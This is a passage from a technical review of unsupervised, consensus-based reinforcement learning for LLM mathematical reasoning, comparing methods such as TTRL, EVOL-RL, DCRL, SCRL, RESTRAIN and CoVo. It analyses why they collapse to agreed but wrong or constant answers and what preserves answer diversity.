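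Nearly all settings eventually degraded. A longer run that combined the most stable choices also collapsed, at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. "Stable" in the table therefore means only that a run did not collapse during a fairly short test.

He et al. say the KL penalty has little effect because it and the reward pull in opposite directions, making training oscillate between them. They add that a penalty designed for a fixed reward can't stabilize a reward that changes with the policy. Both explanations may be true, but they report only one penalty strength, and it is so low that the theory predicts almost complete collapse even without these effects. Testing strengths up to 0.1 or 0.5 would show whether a penalty strong enough to preserve variety also blocks the early gains.

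Their explanation of why a lower temperature speeds up convergence is less convincing. They argue that lowering the temperature reduces the effective KL coefficient, but the temperature runs had no KL term. Low-temperature rollouts agree more often, which is enough to explain the faster convergence.

With confidence rewards for low token entropy, average log-probability or raw probability, a temperature of 1.2 delayed collapse considerably, and confidence tracked correctness better than at lower temperatures. With the self-certainty reward, the same temperature kept token entropy high throughout and lowered test scores. The KL penalty had little effect with any of these rewards, though it modestly improved label accuracy with the two per-token rewards.

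In sweeps by He and colleagues, the choice of settings moved the collapse of one starting model from under 20 steps to about 1,000. This contradicts their abstract's conclusion that the starting model determines when collapse comes, "rather than engineering choices". Good settings delayed collapse, but none in these runs kept a model stable indefinitely. The sweeps did not include an entropy bonus or a wider clipping limit, the two remedies that Zhou and colleagues tested.

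### The bonus and wider clipping without a novelty reward

EVOL-RL supplements the majority vote with a novelty reward for reasoning unlike that of the other rollouts, a token-entropy bonus, and a higher upper clipping limit. Zhou and colleagues removed various combinations of these and trained Qwen3-4B-Base without labels on either MATH-500 or AIME 2024. The last two columns give pass@16 on AIME 2024, in percent. The untrained model scored 32.4%.

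| Novelty reward | Entropy bonus | Wider clipping | Trained on MATH-500 | Trained on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 28.0 | 16.7 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 27.0 | 35.6 |
| Yes | No | No | 38.8 | 26.9 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 31.8 | 26.7 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 38.5 | 31.4 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 43.2 | 40.9 |

The first row is plain TTRL. After training on MATH-500, adding the bonus and the wider limit made no measurable difference, since a one-point difference is less than a third of a problem. After training on AIME 2024, the same two changes raised pass@16 by 19 points, to slightly above the untrained model's score.

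Zhou and colleagues attribute the contrast to problem difficulty. On easier problems, they argue, the majority reward quickly locks the model into one template, and only the novelty reward can break it. Harder problems naturally keep the model exploring, which gives the bonus and the clipping limit more exploration to build on. The first row of the table fits this explanation poorly, because without any remedy the model lost far more coverage on the harder set.

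Another explanation is that the bonus and the wider limit mostly repair losses, and plain TTRL had done little damage in the MATH-500 run. Averaged over the five tests that Zhou and colleagues used, pass@16 looks like this:

| Method | Trained on MATH-500 | Trained on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Plain TTRL | 57.8 | 51.8 |
| Bonus and wider clipping | 61.0 | 66.5 |
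| Full EVOL-RL | 70.0 | 69.0 |

In both cases, the entropy bonus and wider clipping brought coverage back to near the untrained model's level, a gain of about 3 points in one case and 15 in the other. The two changes account for around a quarter of the full method's advantage over TTRL after training on MATH-500, and about 85% of it after training on AIME 2024. The comparison on AIME 2024 alone makes them look less useful on the easier set than they were.

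The number of passes through the problems may also matter. If Zhou and colleagues kept TTRL's settings, they trained for about 80 passes on AIME 2024 and ten on MATH-500. Unlike the consensus reward, the bonus keeps acting when all the sampled answers to a problem agree, so it corrects a model more if most of its training is spent on such problems. Training on 30 MATH problems for 80 passes would separate the effect of repetition from that of difficulty.

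The middle rows suggest that the entropy bonus is not a remedy by itself. With the novelty reward and ordinary clipping, adding the bonus lowered pass@16 from 38.8% to 31.8% after MATH-500 training and left it unchanged after AIME 2024 training. The bonus helped only when combined with the wider clipping limit. However, the AIME 2024 run with the novelty reward and wider clipping but no bonus may have failed, since its model scored within about two points of the untrained model on every test. No run used the bonus or the wider limit alone with a plain majority vote, so the table can't be used to determine which of the two was responsible for the result in the second row.

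Even with the full method, token entropy and response length dropped sharply at first in all three of Zhou and colleagues' training settings, as they did under TTRL. Both later recovered and accuracy rose with them, while TTRL showed no such recovery. Anyone who stopped the run during the initial drop would have concluded that the method didn't work.

### Combining voting, self-certainty and KL-Cov

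If a voting reward doesn't depend on the text and self-certainty doesn't depend on the answer, using both might prevent the failures that each allows alone. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Two is better than one* by giving each rollout two rewards: the share of readable rollouts that agree with its answer, and its self-certainty. They also added KL-Cov, which Cui and colleagues had developed for training with correct rewards.

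The two rewards have different scales. When Joarder and colleagues simply added them, self-certainty contributed roughly ten times as much to the gradient as the other reward, and the best GSM8K score fell from 73.0% to 69.4%. They therefore standardize each reward within each group of seven rollouts and average the two results to get the advantage $A$.

KL-Cov gives each token $i$ in the batch a covariance score,

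$$c_i = \big(\log\pi_\theta(y_i) - \overline{\log\pi_\theta}\big)\big(A_i - \bar A\big),$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. The 2% of tokens with the highest scores get the loss $-\rho_i A_i + \beta_{\mathrm{cov}}\lvert\log\rho_i\rvert$, where $\rho_i$ is the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The other 98% keep the ordinary clipped loss.

A token can score high by being likely in a high-reward rollout or unlikely in a low-reward one. Unlikely tokens in low-reward rollouts should make up most of the 2%. If the average log-probability is −0.3, a token the model was certain of scores at most 0.3 in a rollout with an advantage of 1, while a token with a probability of 1% scores 4.3 in a rollout with an advantage of −1. KL-Cov should therefore mainly slow the suppression of unlikely tokens in low-reward rollouts, including rollouts that disagree with the majority.

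Here are the best and final accuracies for Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on unlabelled MATH problems:

| Training | GSM8K, best → final | MATH500, best → final |
|---|---|---|
| Voting only | 75.0 → 0.0 | 55.6 → 1.4 |
| Self-certainty only | 72.9 → 0.0 | 51.4 → 0.0 |
| Self-certainty and KL-Cov | 72.6 → below 1 | 51.2 → below 1 |
| Both rewards | 73.2 → 1.1 | 53.6 → 2.4 |
| Both rewards and KL-Cov | 73.0 → 64.9 | 55.0 → 50.6 |
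| Known answers | 74.9 → 73.2 | 59.0 → 56.0 |

The runs lasted 340 steps, except for voting only and self-certainty with KL-Cov, which lasted 280. The peaks are almost the same in every row, so the remedies affected how long the gain lasted but not its size. Voting alone failed between steps 120 and 140. Combining the two rewards worked until about step 240, after which the model produced short, template-like responses.

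That delayed failure is to be expected because the two rewards share an optimum. A model that confidently writes the same short text and the same answer to every prompt scores highly on both. Also, once the seven answers to a prompt agree, only self-certainty still provides a reward signal on that prompt, which would explain why the late collapse resembled the one under self-certainty alone.

With KL-Cov added, the model kept 89% of its best GSM8K score and 92% of its best MATH500 score, which is the strongest evidence for a remedy that acts on the update. But the results at different penalty strengths raise doubts about how it works. Joarder and colleagues tried $\beta_{\mathrm{cov}}$ values of 0.0005, 0.05 and 0.1, and all three runs stayed stable through step 280, which they interpret as robustness. However, advantages in these runs are typically about 1 in size, so a penalty gradient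 of 0.0005 can hardly restrain anything. KL-Cov also removes the clipping limit on the tokens it selects, so at the lowest setting it may restrain them less than ordinary GRPO does. Either the change in clipping explains the stability, or chance plays a larger part than is apparent from the curves. Joarder and colleagues acknowledge that each curve comes from a single run.

The penalty also compares the new policy with the one that produced the current batch. Like the moving reference in the convergence theorem, it limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move. This fits the self-certainty result, where KL-Cov raised GSM8K accuracy at step 160 from 22.4% to 46.2%, but accuracy still fell below 1% after step 200. Joarder and colleagues report no run that uses KL-Cov with voting as the only reward, which would be the most direct test for consensus rewards.

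The result for both rewards with KL-Cov held on other models. Qwen2.5-3B kept 95% of its best GSM8K score over 340 steps, though it kept 96% without KL-Cov. KL-Cov did help on MATH500, where the final score was 62.2% with it and 47.4% without. Qwen2.5-7B's single-try accuracy did not decline in 240 steps. The method also preserved coverage, with a pass@16 on MATH500 of 88.2%, compared with 90.6% after training on known answers.

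The self-certainty baseline exaggerates the contrast. It scored 0% on the 7B model from step 100 on, but Joarder and colleagues trained it at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, which Zhao and colleagues had already found too high for a 7B model. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, its GSM8K score fell more gradually, from 76.0% to 61.5% over 200 steps.

The length of training also limits the claim. Joarder and colleagues trained for 340 steps, about a third of the 1,000 that He and colleagues' best configuration completed without collapsing, although Joarder and colleagues used twice as many prompts per step and three times the learning rate. Their 1.5B model had already lost eight points on GSM8K by the end. They claim only resistance to collapse, and their results support no stronger claim.

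### Entropy that grows too far

In the voting-only run, token entropy rose after accuracy collapsed, and responses grew longer, while the extracted answers concentrated in one dominant cluster. An entropy bonus does not prevent this failure, because the collapsed model's token entropy is already high enough to receive a large bonus. Jin and colleagues' version, which applies the bonus only when token entropy drops below its starting value, would stay off in such a run as long as entropy remained high.

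A bonus can also push entropy up until the text stops making sense. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained models with correct rewards. They found that plain GRPO lost its entropy, while adding a term that directly maximizes entropy caused what they call "entropy explosion" and made the policy unstable. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) lists entropy that collapses and then explodes as a common warning sign in this kind of training, and advises checking the spread of rewards and the response length too.

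Small changes at each token can cause the explosion. Suppose a model moves just 1% of its probability at each position to tokens chosen uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000. If all the probability was previously on one token, entropy rises from 0 to only 0.17 nats per token, well within the normal range for a reasoning model. But a 1,000-token response now contains ten random tokens on average. The bonus rewards this entropy just as much as entropy from a healthy choice between several sensible next steps, and it is largest when the distribution is uniform over the entire vocabulary.

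With an answer key, incoherent reasoning soon produces wrong answers, which lowers the reward. A consensus reward falls only if the incoherence makes the answers disagree. If every garbled response still ends in the same boxed number, as in the late SRT outputs, the group earns full reward and only a weak KL penalty limits the drift. An entropy bonus large enough to affect training could therefore speed up this form of collapse. No experiment covered here has tested this directly, because Zhou and colleagues used a small coefficient and their runs settled at a moderate entropy.

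Cao and colleagues apply a KL penalty only to tokens whose entropy is below a threshold, with a stronger penalty on those that also have high covariance. They also sort the training problems by semantic entropy, so that the model starts with problems on which its sampled answers mostly agree and moves on to those with scattered answers. With correct rewards, this order goes from easy to hard. With a consensus reward, the first problems would include confident mistakes, and the last would be those on which the model is most likely to switch to a stock answer.

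A trainer could instead keep answer entropy above a minimum, for example by withholding the reward whenever more than 90% of the rollouts on a prompt give the same answer. When the majority answer is right, this would lower single-try accuracy by about ten percentage points, which a vote over several rollouts could recover. When it is wrong and the correct answer keeps a probability of 5%, pass@16 would be 56% instead of zero. But this would not stop the model from giving different prompts the same answer, since it could meet the minimum by answering "1" in 90% of its attempts at every problem.

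## Do rewards for different answers or reasoning paths work?

Rewarding variety can keep coverage above the untrained model's, at least for the length of the published runs. But most of these methods still favour the majority answer once agreement is strong, and none that researchers have tested with a consensus reward rewards the model for giving different answers to different prompts.

"Variety" can mean three things here, each with its own entropy. A model can reach the same answer by different routes (the entropy of the text given the answer, $H(Y\mid A,X)$). It can give different answers to the same prompt (answer entropy, $H(A\mid X)$). Its answers can also differ across prompts (marginal answer entropy, $H(A)$). A reward can raise one of these entropies without changing the other two.

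### Different routes to one answer

EVOL-RL, the method of Zhou and colleagues, mostly rewards different routes. It keeps TTRL's majority vote, then ranks the rollouts on each side of the vote by how unusual their reasoning is:

1. An embedding model turns the reasoning in each rollout into a vector. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the two pieces of reasoning are.
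2. For each rollout $i$, the trainer computes $\bar s_i$, its average similarity to the others on its side of the vote, and $m_i$, its highest similarity to any other rollout. The novelty score is $u_i = 1 - (0.5\,\bar s_i + 0.5\,m_i)$.
3. The trainer rescales the scores on each side so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. This gives $\tilde u_i$.
4. A rollout with the majority answer earns $0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde u_i$. Any other readable rollout earns $-1 + 0.5\,\tilde u_i$, and an unreadable one earns −1.

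Here is an invented group of six rollouts. A and B are nearly identical, D uses another method, and E resembles the majority solutions but makes a mistake. The last column is the GRPO advantage.

| Rollout | Answer | $\bar s$ | $m$ | Novelty $u$ | Rescaled $\tilde u$ | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.46 |
| B | 12 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.46 |
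| C | 12 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.59 | +0.59 |
| D | 12 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.18 |
| E | 7 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.70 |
| F | 30 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.98 |

A plain majority reward would give each of the top four rollouts an advantage of +0.71. EVOL-RL gives D more than twice the advantage of the near-copies, so the less common method becomes relatively more likely.

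E and F have the highest raw novelty in the group but still receive lower rewards than every majority rollout, because the two reward bands never overlap. Minority rollouts can have positive advantages only when agreement is very weak. If rescaled novelty averages one half among both majority and minority rollouts, the group's mean reward is $1.5s - 0.75$ for a majority share $s$, and even the most novel minority rollout exceeds this mean only if $s$ is below one sixth. Above that share, every update favours the majority answer, much as in TTRL.

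The rescaling also penalizes small minorities. A lone dissenting answer has both the lowest and the highest novelty on its side, so its rescaled novelty is 0 and it earns −1, the same as an unreadable response. Zhou and colleagues argue that the score protects "almost correct" solutions whose mistake is rare, because these differ from the other wrong answers. In the example, it doesn't protect E, because F differs just as much from the other wrong answers and is further from the majority.

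### What EVOL-RL achieved

The results are better than this analysis suggests. These are averages over the five tests that Zhou and colleagues used, with pass@1 and pass@16 in percent:

| Model | Training problems | Untrained | TTRL | EVOL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | MATH training set | 31.3 / 62.6 | 34.7 / 59.1 | 41.4 / 70.0 |
| 4B | MATH-500 | 31.3 / 62.6 | 36.1 / 57.8 | 40.8 / 70.0 |
| 4B | AIME 2024 | 31.3 / 62.6 | 34.8 / 51.8 | 41.0 / 69.0 |
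| 8B | MATH training set | 31.5 / 65.5 | 41.0 / 63.1 | 46.0 / 72.6 |
| 8B | MATH-500 | 31.5 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.9 | 46.3 / 73.4 |
| 8B | AIME 2024 | 31.5 / 65.5 | 39.2 / 55.1 | 44.9 / 68.6 |

Pass@16 ended above the untrained model's in 29 of the 30 combinations of model, training set and test. The exception was the 8B model trained and tested on AIME 2024, which fell from 39.4% to 38.1%. The method also worked on OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, where pass@16 on AIME 2024 rose from 13.5% to 30.3%, while TTRL lowered it to 10.8%. On MMLU-Pro, which is not a mathematics test, the 8B model's pass@4 rose from 74.5% to 78.5%. (The paper's abstract gives lower scores on AIME 2025 for the 4B model trained on AIME 2024 than its table does, 16.4% and 37.9% instead of 17.1% and 42.0%. The difference doesn't affect the comparison.)

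The accuracy of the 16-rollout vote, which supplies the labels, also rose a second time under EVOL-RL, after TTRL's had levelled off. A method that only preserved different phrasings of the same answers could not have improved this accuracy.

The answers also didn't converge in these runs. After training on AIME 2024, the 4B model scored 20.6% on those problems with one attempt and 40.9% with 16, whereas TTRL scored 16.7% with either. The novelty reward doesn't fully explain this, because the gap between one attempt and 16 was ten points with that reward alone and 18 points with only the entropy bonus and wider clipping. The three additions also raised AIME scores with 16 attempts by 7% to 12% when an answer key determined the rewards, so their benefit isn't limited to preventing false consensus.

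### What counts as novel reasoning?

When all the rollouts reach the same answer, a plain majority reward gives no gradient. EVOL-RL still gives one because the novelty scores differ. This keeps some pressure towards variety, but its strength doesn't depend on how much the rollouts differ. Three rollouts with raw novelties of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 get rewards of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and so do three with novelties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. GRPO turns both sets of rewards into advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. When the solutions are nearly identical, the update therefore mostly reinforces small differences in wording.

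A model can also raise its novelty score by paraphrasing or adding a digression. To check that the embeddings capture reasoning, Zhou and colleagues compared eight rollouts on one AIME 2025 problem. Six ended in 19, one in 31 and one in 7221. The six were extremely similar to one another and clearly different from the other two. This shows that the embeddings can separate solutions with different answers. But in EVOL-RL, the embeddings mostly have to separate different methods that lead to the same answer, and the eight rollouts include no clear example of that. A better check would be whether a geometric solution gets a higher novelty score than an algebraic solution to the same problem and a reworded copy of that algebraic solution.

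EVOL-RL has a related weakness with outputs like those SRT produced late in training, which had random text before a boxed 1. It would count every such response as readable and in the majority, and would probably give the highest novelty scores to those with the strangest text. It compares similarity only among rollouts for one prompt, so it doesn't penalize giving the same answer to every prompt. Zhou and colleagues did not train on DAPO, where SRT collapsed in this way, so their results don't show whether EVOL-RL would prevent it.

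### What the proof guarantees

Zhou and colleagues also prove that a reward for dissimilar responses prevents collapse onto a single one. For one question, let $d(y,y')$ measure how different two responses are. The objective, with $y$ and $y'$ sampled independently from the policy, is

$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \Pr[\,y \text{ is correct}\,] + \lambda\,\mathbb E\big[d(y,y')\big].$$

If $\lambda$ is below $1/(2D_{\max})$, where $D_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference, no gain in variety can make up for a wrong response. The best policy therefore gives only correct ones. Suppose these fall into several methods, with a difference of $D_{\text{in}}$ between two responses that use the same method and a larger $D_{\text{out}}$ between responses that use different ones. The best policy then gives method $m$, which has $N_m$ distinct responses, a probability proportional to $1/a_m$, with

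$$a_m = D_{\text{out}} - D_{\text{in}} + \frac{D_{\text{in}}}{N_m}.$$

With $D_{\text{out}}=0.4$ and $D_{\text{in}}=0.1$, a method with four possible responses gets a probability of 0.55 and a method with only one gets 0.45. Without the diversity term, all splits are equally good, including one that drops a method.

This theorem is about correct answers and assumes that the reward never changes. EVOL-RL has no access to the correct answers, so it rewards the majority answer, which can change during training. If the majority answer stays fixed, the same proof applies with "majority" in place of "correct". The best policy then uses every method that leads to the majority answer and gives every other answer zero probability. Its reasoning is varied, but its answer entropy is zero, even if the majority is wrong.

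The proof also uses a different reward from the experiments. Its diversity term increases as the whole group of responses becomes more varied. In the experiments, EVOL-RL rescales novelty separately among responses that match the majority answer and those that don't, so a group of near-copies can receive as much total reward as a group with several distinct methods. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the measured gains or why the answers stayed varied.

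### A second vote from a disturbed model

To preserve alternatives to the majority answer, a method has to change which answers earn the reward. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a second vote. Its method, DCRL, first samples rollouts from the current policy, called the anchor. It then copies the model and takes one gradient step on the copy with the loss $-\log(1-p)$ for each sampled token of probability $p$. This step lowers a token's score in proportion to $p$, so it mostly suppresses tokens the model was confident about. DCRL samples a second set of rollouts from this altered copy, called the explorer, and then discards the copy.

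If $p_0(a)$ and $p_1(a)$ are the shares of answer $a$ in the two sets, the pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean,

$$\frac{2\,p_0(a)\,p_1(a)}{p_0(a)+p_1(a)}.$$

Suppose 60% of the anchor's rollouts answer 7 and 30% answer 12, while the explorer's shares are 20% and 40%. The harmonic mean is 0.30 for 7 and 0.34 for 12, so 12 becomes the pseudo-label, although 7 would win an ordinary vote. Rollouts that answer 12 get a reward of 1, those that answer 7, the anchor's majority answer, get 0.5, and the rest get 0.

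The partial reward is meant to keep the majority answer from getting a negative advantage, but it doesn't always do so. DCRL trains on both sets of rollouts when the anchor's recent agreement averages more than one half. In the example, the mean reward over both sets is 0.55, so the reward for 7 is slightly below average and the reward for 12 is well above it.

The second vote helps if correct answers survive the disturbance better than wrong ones, but a wrong answer that follows from a deep misconception may survive it too. The harmonic mean is zero for any answer missing from either set, so a correct answer that only the explorer gives cannot win if another answer appears in both. When the anchor's answers all agree but the explorer's do not, DCRL rewards the anchor's answer and penalizes the explorer's alternatives. Plain voting would give no gradient on such prompts, so DCRL adds pressure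 towards agreement there.

Du and colleagues trained three models for two passes over DAPO-Math-14k, a cleaned version of the DAPO problems. These are their average single-try accuracies over eight tests, in percent:

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | DCRL | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.3 | 27.8 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.0 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.9 | 50.2 | 50.9 | 53.5 |

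DCRL clearly improves on TTRL for the Llama model, but by one point or less for the Qwen models. All the scores are for single attempts, so they don't show whether DCRL preserves coverage.

### Withholding reward when agreement is weak

SCRL, from *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), sometimes picks no winning answer, because GRPO reinforces each rollout that supports the winner more strongly when the consensus is weaker. If a share $f$ of the rollouts earns reward 1 and the rest earn 0, each rewarded rollout has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. This is 0.58 for a majority of 75%, but 2.65 for a leading answer with only 12.5%.

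SCRL therefore rewards the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 points. With 32 rollouts, that means at least 12 votes and a lead of at least five. SCRL also penalizes an answer that has less than 12.5% of the votes *and* whose rollouts have above-average token entropy. The reward for a rollout with answer $a$ is

$$R = p(a)\,\mathbf 1[a=y^+] + \big(p(a)-0.125\big)\,\mathbf 1[a\in\mathcal N^-] - 0.1\,\big(\bar H(a)-\bar H\big).$$

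Here $p(a)$ is the share of answer $a$, $y^+$ is the rewarded answer if there is one, and $\mathcal N^-$ is the set of penalized answers. $\bar H(a)$ is the average token entropy of the rollouts with answer $a$, and $\bar H$ is the average over all rollouts.

Suppose 13 of 32 rollouts give one answer, ten give another, and nine give answers that occur once each. The lead is only three votes, so SCRL doesn't choose between the top two. If five of the nine single answers are uncertain enough to be penalized, those five get advantages of −2.32 and the other 27 rollouts get +0.43, ignoring the small entropy term. Both leading answers therefore gain, whereas TTRL would have rewarded the first and suppressed the second.

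This delays the choice until one answer is clearly ahead, and SCRL then reinforces that answer. A wrong answer with 20 of 32 votes easily passes both thresholds. The entropy term also favours answers the model reaches confidently, so SCRL protects against scattered votes but not confident mistakes.

The evidence for SCRL is strongest on Minerva, a dataset where TTRL failed. With 32 rollouts per vote, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 41.6% under SCRL, while TTRL peaked at 14.5% before what Yan and colleagues call significant degradation. On the other four tests, SCRL's average lead was 2.8 points. Nearly all of that came from AIME 2025, where SCRL scored 26.9% and TTRL 16.8%, a difference of about three problems. With Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL did worse than TTRL on Minerva, by 2.1 points with 32 rollouts and 4.0 with 64. TTRL was stable in that setting, so withholding rewards probably discarded useful votes.

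### RESTRAIN and the effect of its penalty

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) treats every sampled answer as a possible label. For each answer, it computes the GRPO loss as if that answer were correct, then averages the losses, giving more weight to more common answers. The model can therefore learn something from a correct minority answer.

The leader still has the advantage. If three answers have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the weights equal the shares, the combined advantages are +0.20, −0.14 and −0.30. With only the majority answer as the label, they would be +1, −1 and −1. Weighting the labels makes the push towards the majority much weaker without reversing it. (In practice, Yu and colleagues compute the weights with a bell-shaped function of the share, so the exact values depend on its settings.)

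RESTRAIN also penalizes prompts with weak agreement. If the largest group of matching answers, $M$, has fewer than $\kappa$ rollouts, all rewards become 0 and every rollout gets an advantage of $-\delta$. Yu and colleagues expect this to encourage other reasoning paths. But the average gradient from the penalty, for a group of $n$ rollouts, is

$$-\frac{\delta}{n}\,\nabla_\theta \Pr(M<\kappa),$$

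which moves the policy towards groups with *larger* majorities. The case of two rollouts and $\kappa=2$ makes this easy to see. The penalty applies whenever the two answers differ, and penalizing disagreement is the same as rewarding agreement, apart from a constant. In real runs, the effect of small groups and repeated updates may differ from the average. Jin and colleagues' run with only negative advantages gained token entropy, for example. But the penalty is not a reward for answer variety.

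A third component puts less weight on prompts for which a frozen copy of the starting model gives inconsistent answers. Because this copy is frozen, the model can't increase a prompt's weight by becoming more confident during training.

RESTRAIN produces large accuracy gains over TTRL. After training on 14,000 DAPO problems, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.0% on six tests with RESTRAIN, 42.2% with TTRL and 51.4% with known answers. RESTRAIN came close to known answers in large part because of the science questions in MMLU, where the model scored 80.9% with RESTRAIN and 73.7% with known answers. On the four mathematics tests, it averaged 46.1% with RESTRAIN, 40.0% with TTRL and 49.0% with known answers. OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base averaged 35.8% with RESTRAIN, 30.6% with TTRL and 39.6% with known answers.

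RESTRAIN beats TTRL by a much larger margin than DCRL does, but the two methods can't be ranked by these margins because the groups' baselines differ too much. On MATH-500, Du and colleagues report 47.4% for the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base, while Yu and colleagues report 68.0%. After training on known answers, the scores are 76.8% and 85.0%, respectively. Ranking the methods would require comparing them in the same training setup.

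### CoVo's curiosity term

CoVo, the method of Zhang and colleagues, judges an answer by how steadily the reasoning leads to it. At each step of a solution, it measures which of the sampled answers the model currently finds most likely. The reward is high if that is usually the solution's own final answer and rarely changes late in the text. This comparison needs several different answers, so Zhang and colleagues add a curiosity reward to keep the model exploring. For each reasoning step it is

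$$r_{\text{cur}} = -\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p_j(y_j) - \ln\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\parallel U)+1\big),$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the step, $p_j(y_j)$ the probability of the token the model wrote, $P$ its token distribution and $U$ the uniform distribution. The first part pays for unlikely tokens. Its expected value is the average token entropy, so it works much like an entropy bonus, and an unusual phrase earns as much as an unusual answer. The second part penalizes distributions that are far from uniform, but it changes slowly. With a vocabulary of 150,000, raising the entropy from 0.3 to 3 nats lowers the penalty by only about 0.24.

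Zhang and colleagues warn that a model can earn a high reward under majority voting by answering "0" to every problem. The main reward in their own method, CoVo, doesn't remove that incentive. If all rollouts answer 0, then 0 is the only sampled answer, so it is the most likely one at every step and the main reward reaches its maximum. In their analysis, they set aside prompts with identical answers because such prompts provide little learning signal, but excluding these prompts removes the update without penalizing the collapsed state. CoVo's accuracy on MATH-500 was within half a point of TTRL's for both Llama3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

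### Paying for rare answers

The most direct reward for answer variety comes from training with an answer key. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that a model gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, even over many samples. That is few enough to count them, so they adapted a standard exploration bonus and added it to the advantage:

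$$b(x,a)=\min\Big\{1,\sqrt{1/N(x,a)}\Big\},$$

where $N(x,a)$ is how often the model has given answer $a$ to question $x$ so far in training. An answer's bonus is 1 at its first appearance and 0.1 after 100. To stop the model from earning the bonus by simply writing odd numbers, they apply the update to the reasoning and not to the answer itself.

This plain bonus helped the models solve more training questions but did not consistently improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it led the models back to wrong answers too often. A second version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gains reward if it has occurred fewer than four times and loses reward if it has occurred more often. A third version penalizes repeated answers within the current batch, which directly targets the variety of a finished model's samples. With three random seeds per setting,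 both of these versions beat ordinary training at nearly every $k$ from 1 to 32, for both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base.

Their measurements also show that a loss of variety on some questions spreads to others. During ordinary training with an answer key, the models gave fewer different answers than the base model even to questions they had never solved. Every answer to those questions earned a reward of 0, so they gave no reward gradient, and the narrowing must have come mainly from training on other questions.

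A consensus reward would make these bonuses less effective. After the bonus fades, a rare correct answer still earns a reward if it is graded against an answer key, but not if it is graded by majority vote. The bonus would also need a large coefficient. If 24 of 32 rollouts agree, the GRPO advantages of the majority and of a dissenter differ by 2.3, and if 31 agree, by 5.7. Since the bonus is at most 1, its coefficient would have to be at least as large as this gap for a new answer to match an old majority.

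A penalty on repetition doesn't fade. Suppose the majority answer earns 1 and every answer loses $c$ times its share of the rollouts. If the dissenting answers are widely scattered, training settles when the majority share is about $1/c$. Setting $c$ to 1.25 would hold that share near 80%, while setting it to 1 or less would still allow full collapse. The trainer's choice of $c$ therefore fixes the final level of agreement in advance, whether the majority is right or wrong.

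*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists several related methods for models trained on verifiable rewards, including bonuses based on hidden states, a separate model's assessment of semantic diversity, and random network distillation, which rewards text that is unfamiliar to a small predictor network. None of these methods determines which of the newly found answers to reinforce when there is no answer key.

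### Making the answer depend on the question

Research on unsupervised classification has dealt with the problem of constant answers for much longer. A classifier trained without labels can become perfectly confident by putting every image in the same class. *Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization* (Krause, Perona and Gomes, 2010) trained classifiers to balance class separation, class balance and classifier complexity. The first two together correspond to the mutual information between input and output, $H(A)-H(A\mid X)$.

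Zhang and Boykov (2023) call the two parts "decisiveness" and "fairness" in *Discriminative Entropy Clustering and its Relation to K-means and SVM*. A decisive classifier has low $H(A\mid X)$, and a fair one uses all the classes, which keeps $H(A)$ high. A consensus reward encourages only decisiveness.

In the toy case with four prompts, always answering 7 gives a mutual information of 0 bits. Always giving the correct answer gives 2 bits, and so does always giving the next prompt's answer. The measure therefore rules out a constant answer but doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

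To use mutual information as a reward, a trainer could pay each rollout

$$r(x,a)=\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{\bar p(a)},$$

where $p(a\mid x)$ is the answer's share on this prompt and $\bar p(a)$ its share over all prompts. The average of this reward is exactly $I(X;A)$. A constant answer earns $\log 1 = 0$ everywhere.

This works well for class labels because there are few classes and many inputs. With ten classes and thousands of images, the classifier has to put many images in each class, and because its complexity is limited, it tends to group similar images together. The trainer also often knows roughly how large each class should be. A multiple-choice test with evenly distributed correct options is similar.

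Open numerical answers lack these constraints. If no answer occurs on more than one prompt in a batch of 32, then $\bar p(a) = p(a\mid x)/32$ for every answer, and every rollout receives a reward of $\log 32$, or 3.47 nats, whether the rollouts on a prompt all agree or all differ. In this case the reward depends on neither agreement nor correctness. A model could get the full reward by copying a number from the question that no other question contains.

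The reward also penalizes correct answers that are the same for different problems. If two of the 32 problems have the answer 1 and the model solves all 32, rollouts on those two problems receive $\log 16$, or 2.77 nats, instead of 3.47. This penalty matters because small whole numbers are common answers in mathematics, and nobody knows in advance how common they should be in a new set of problems.

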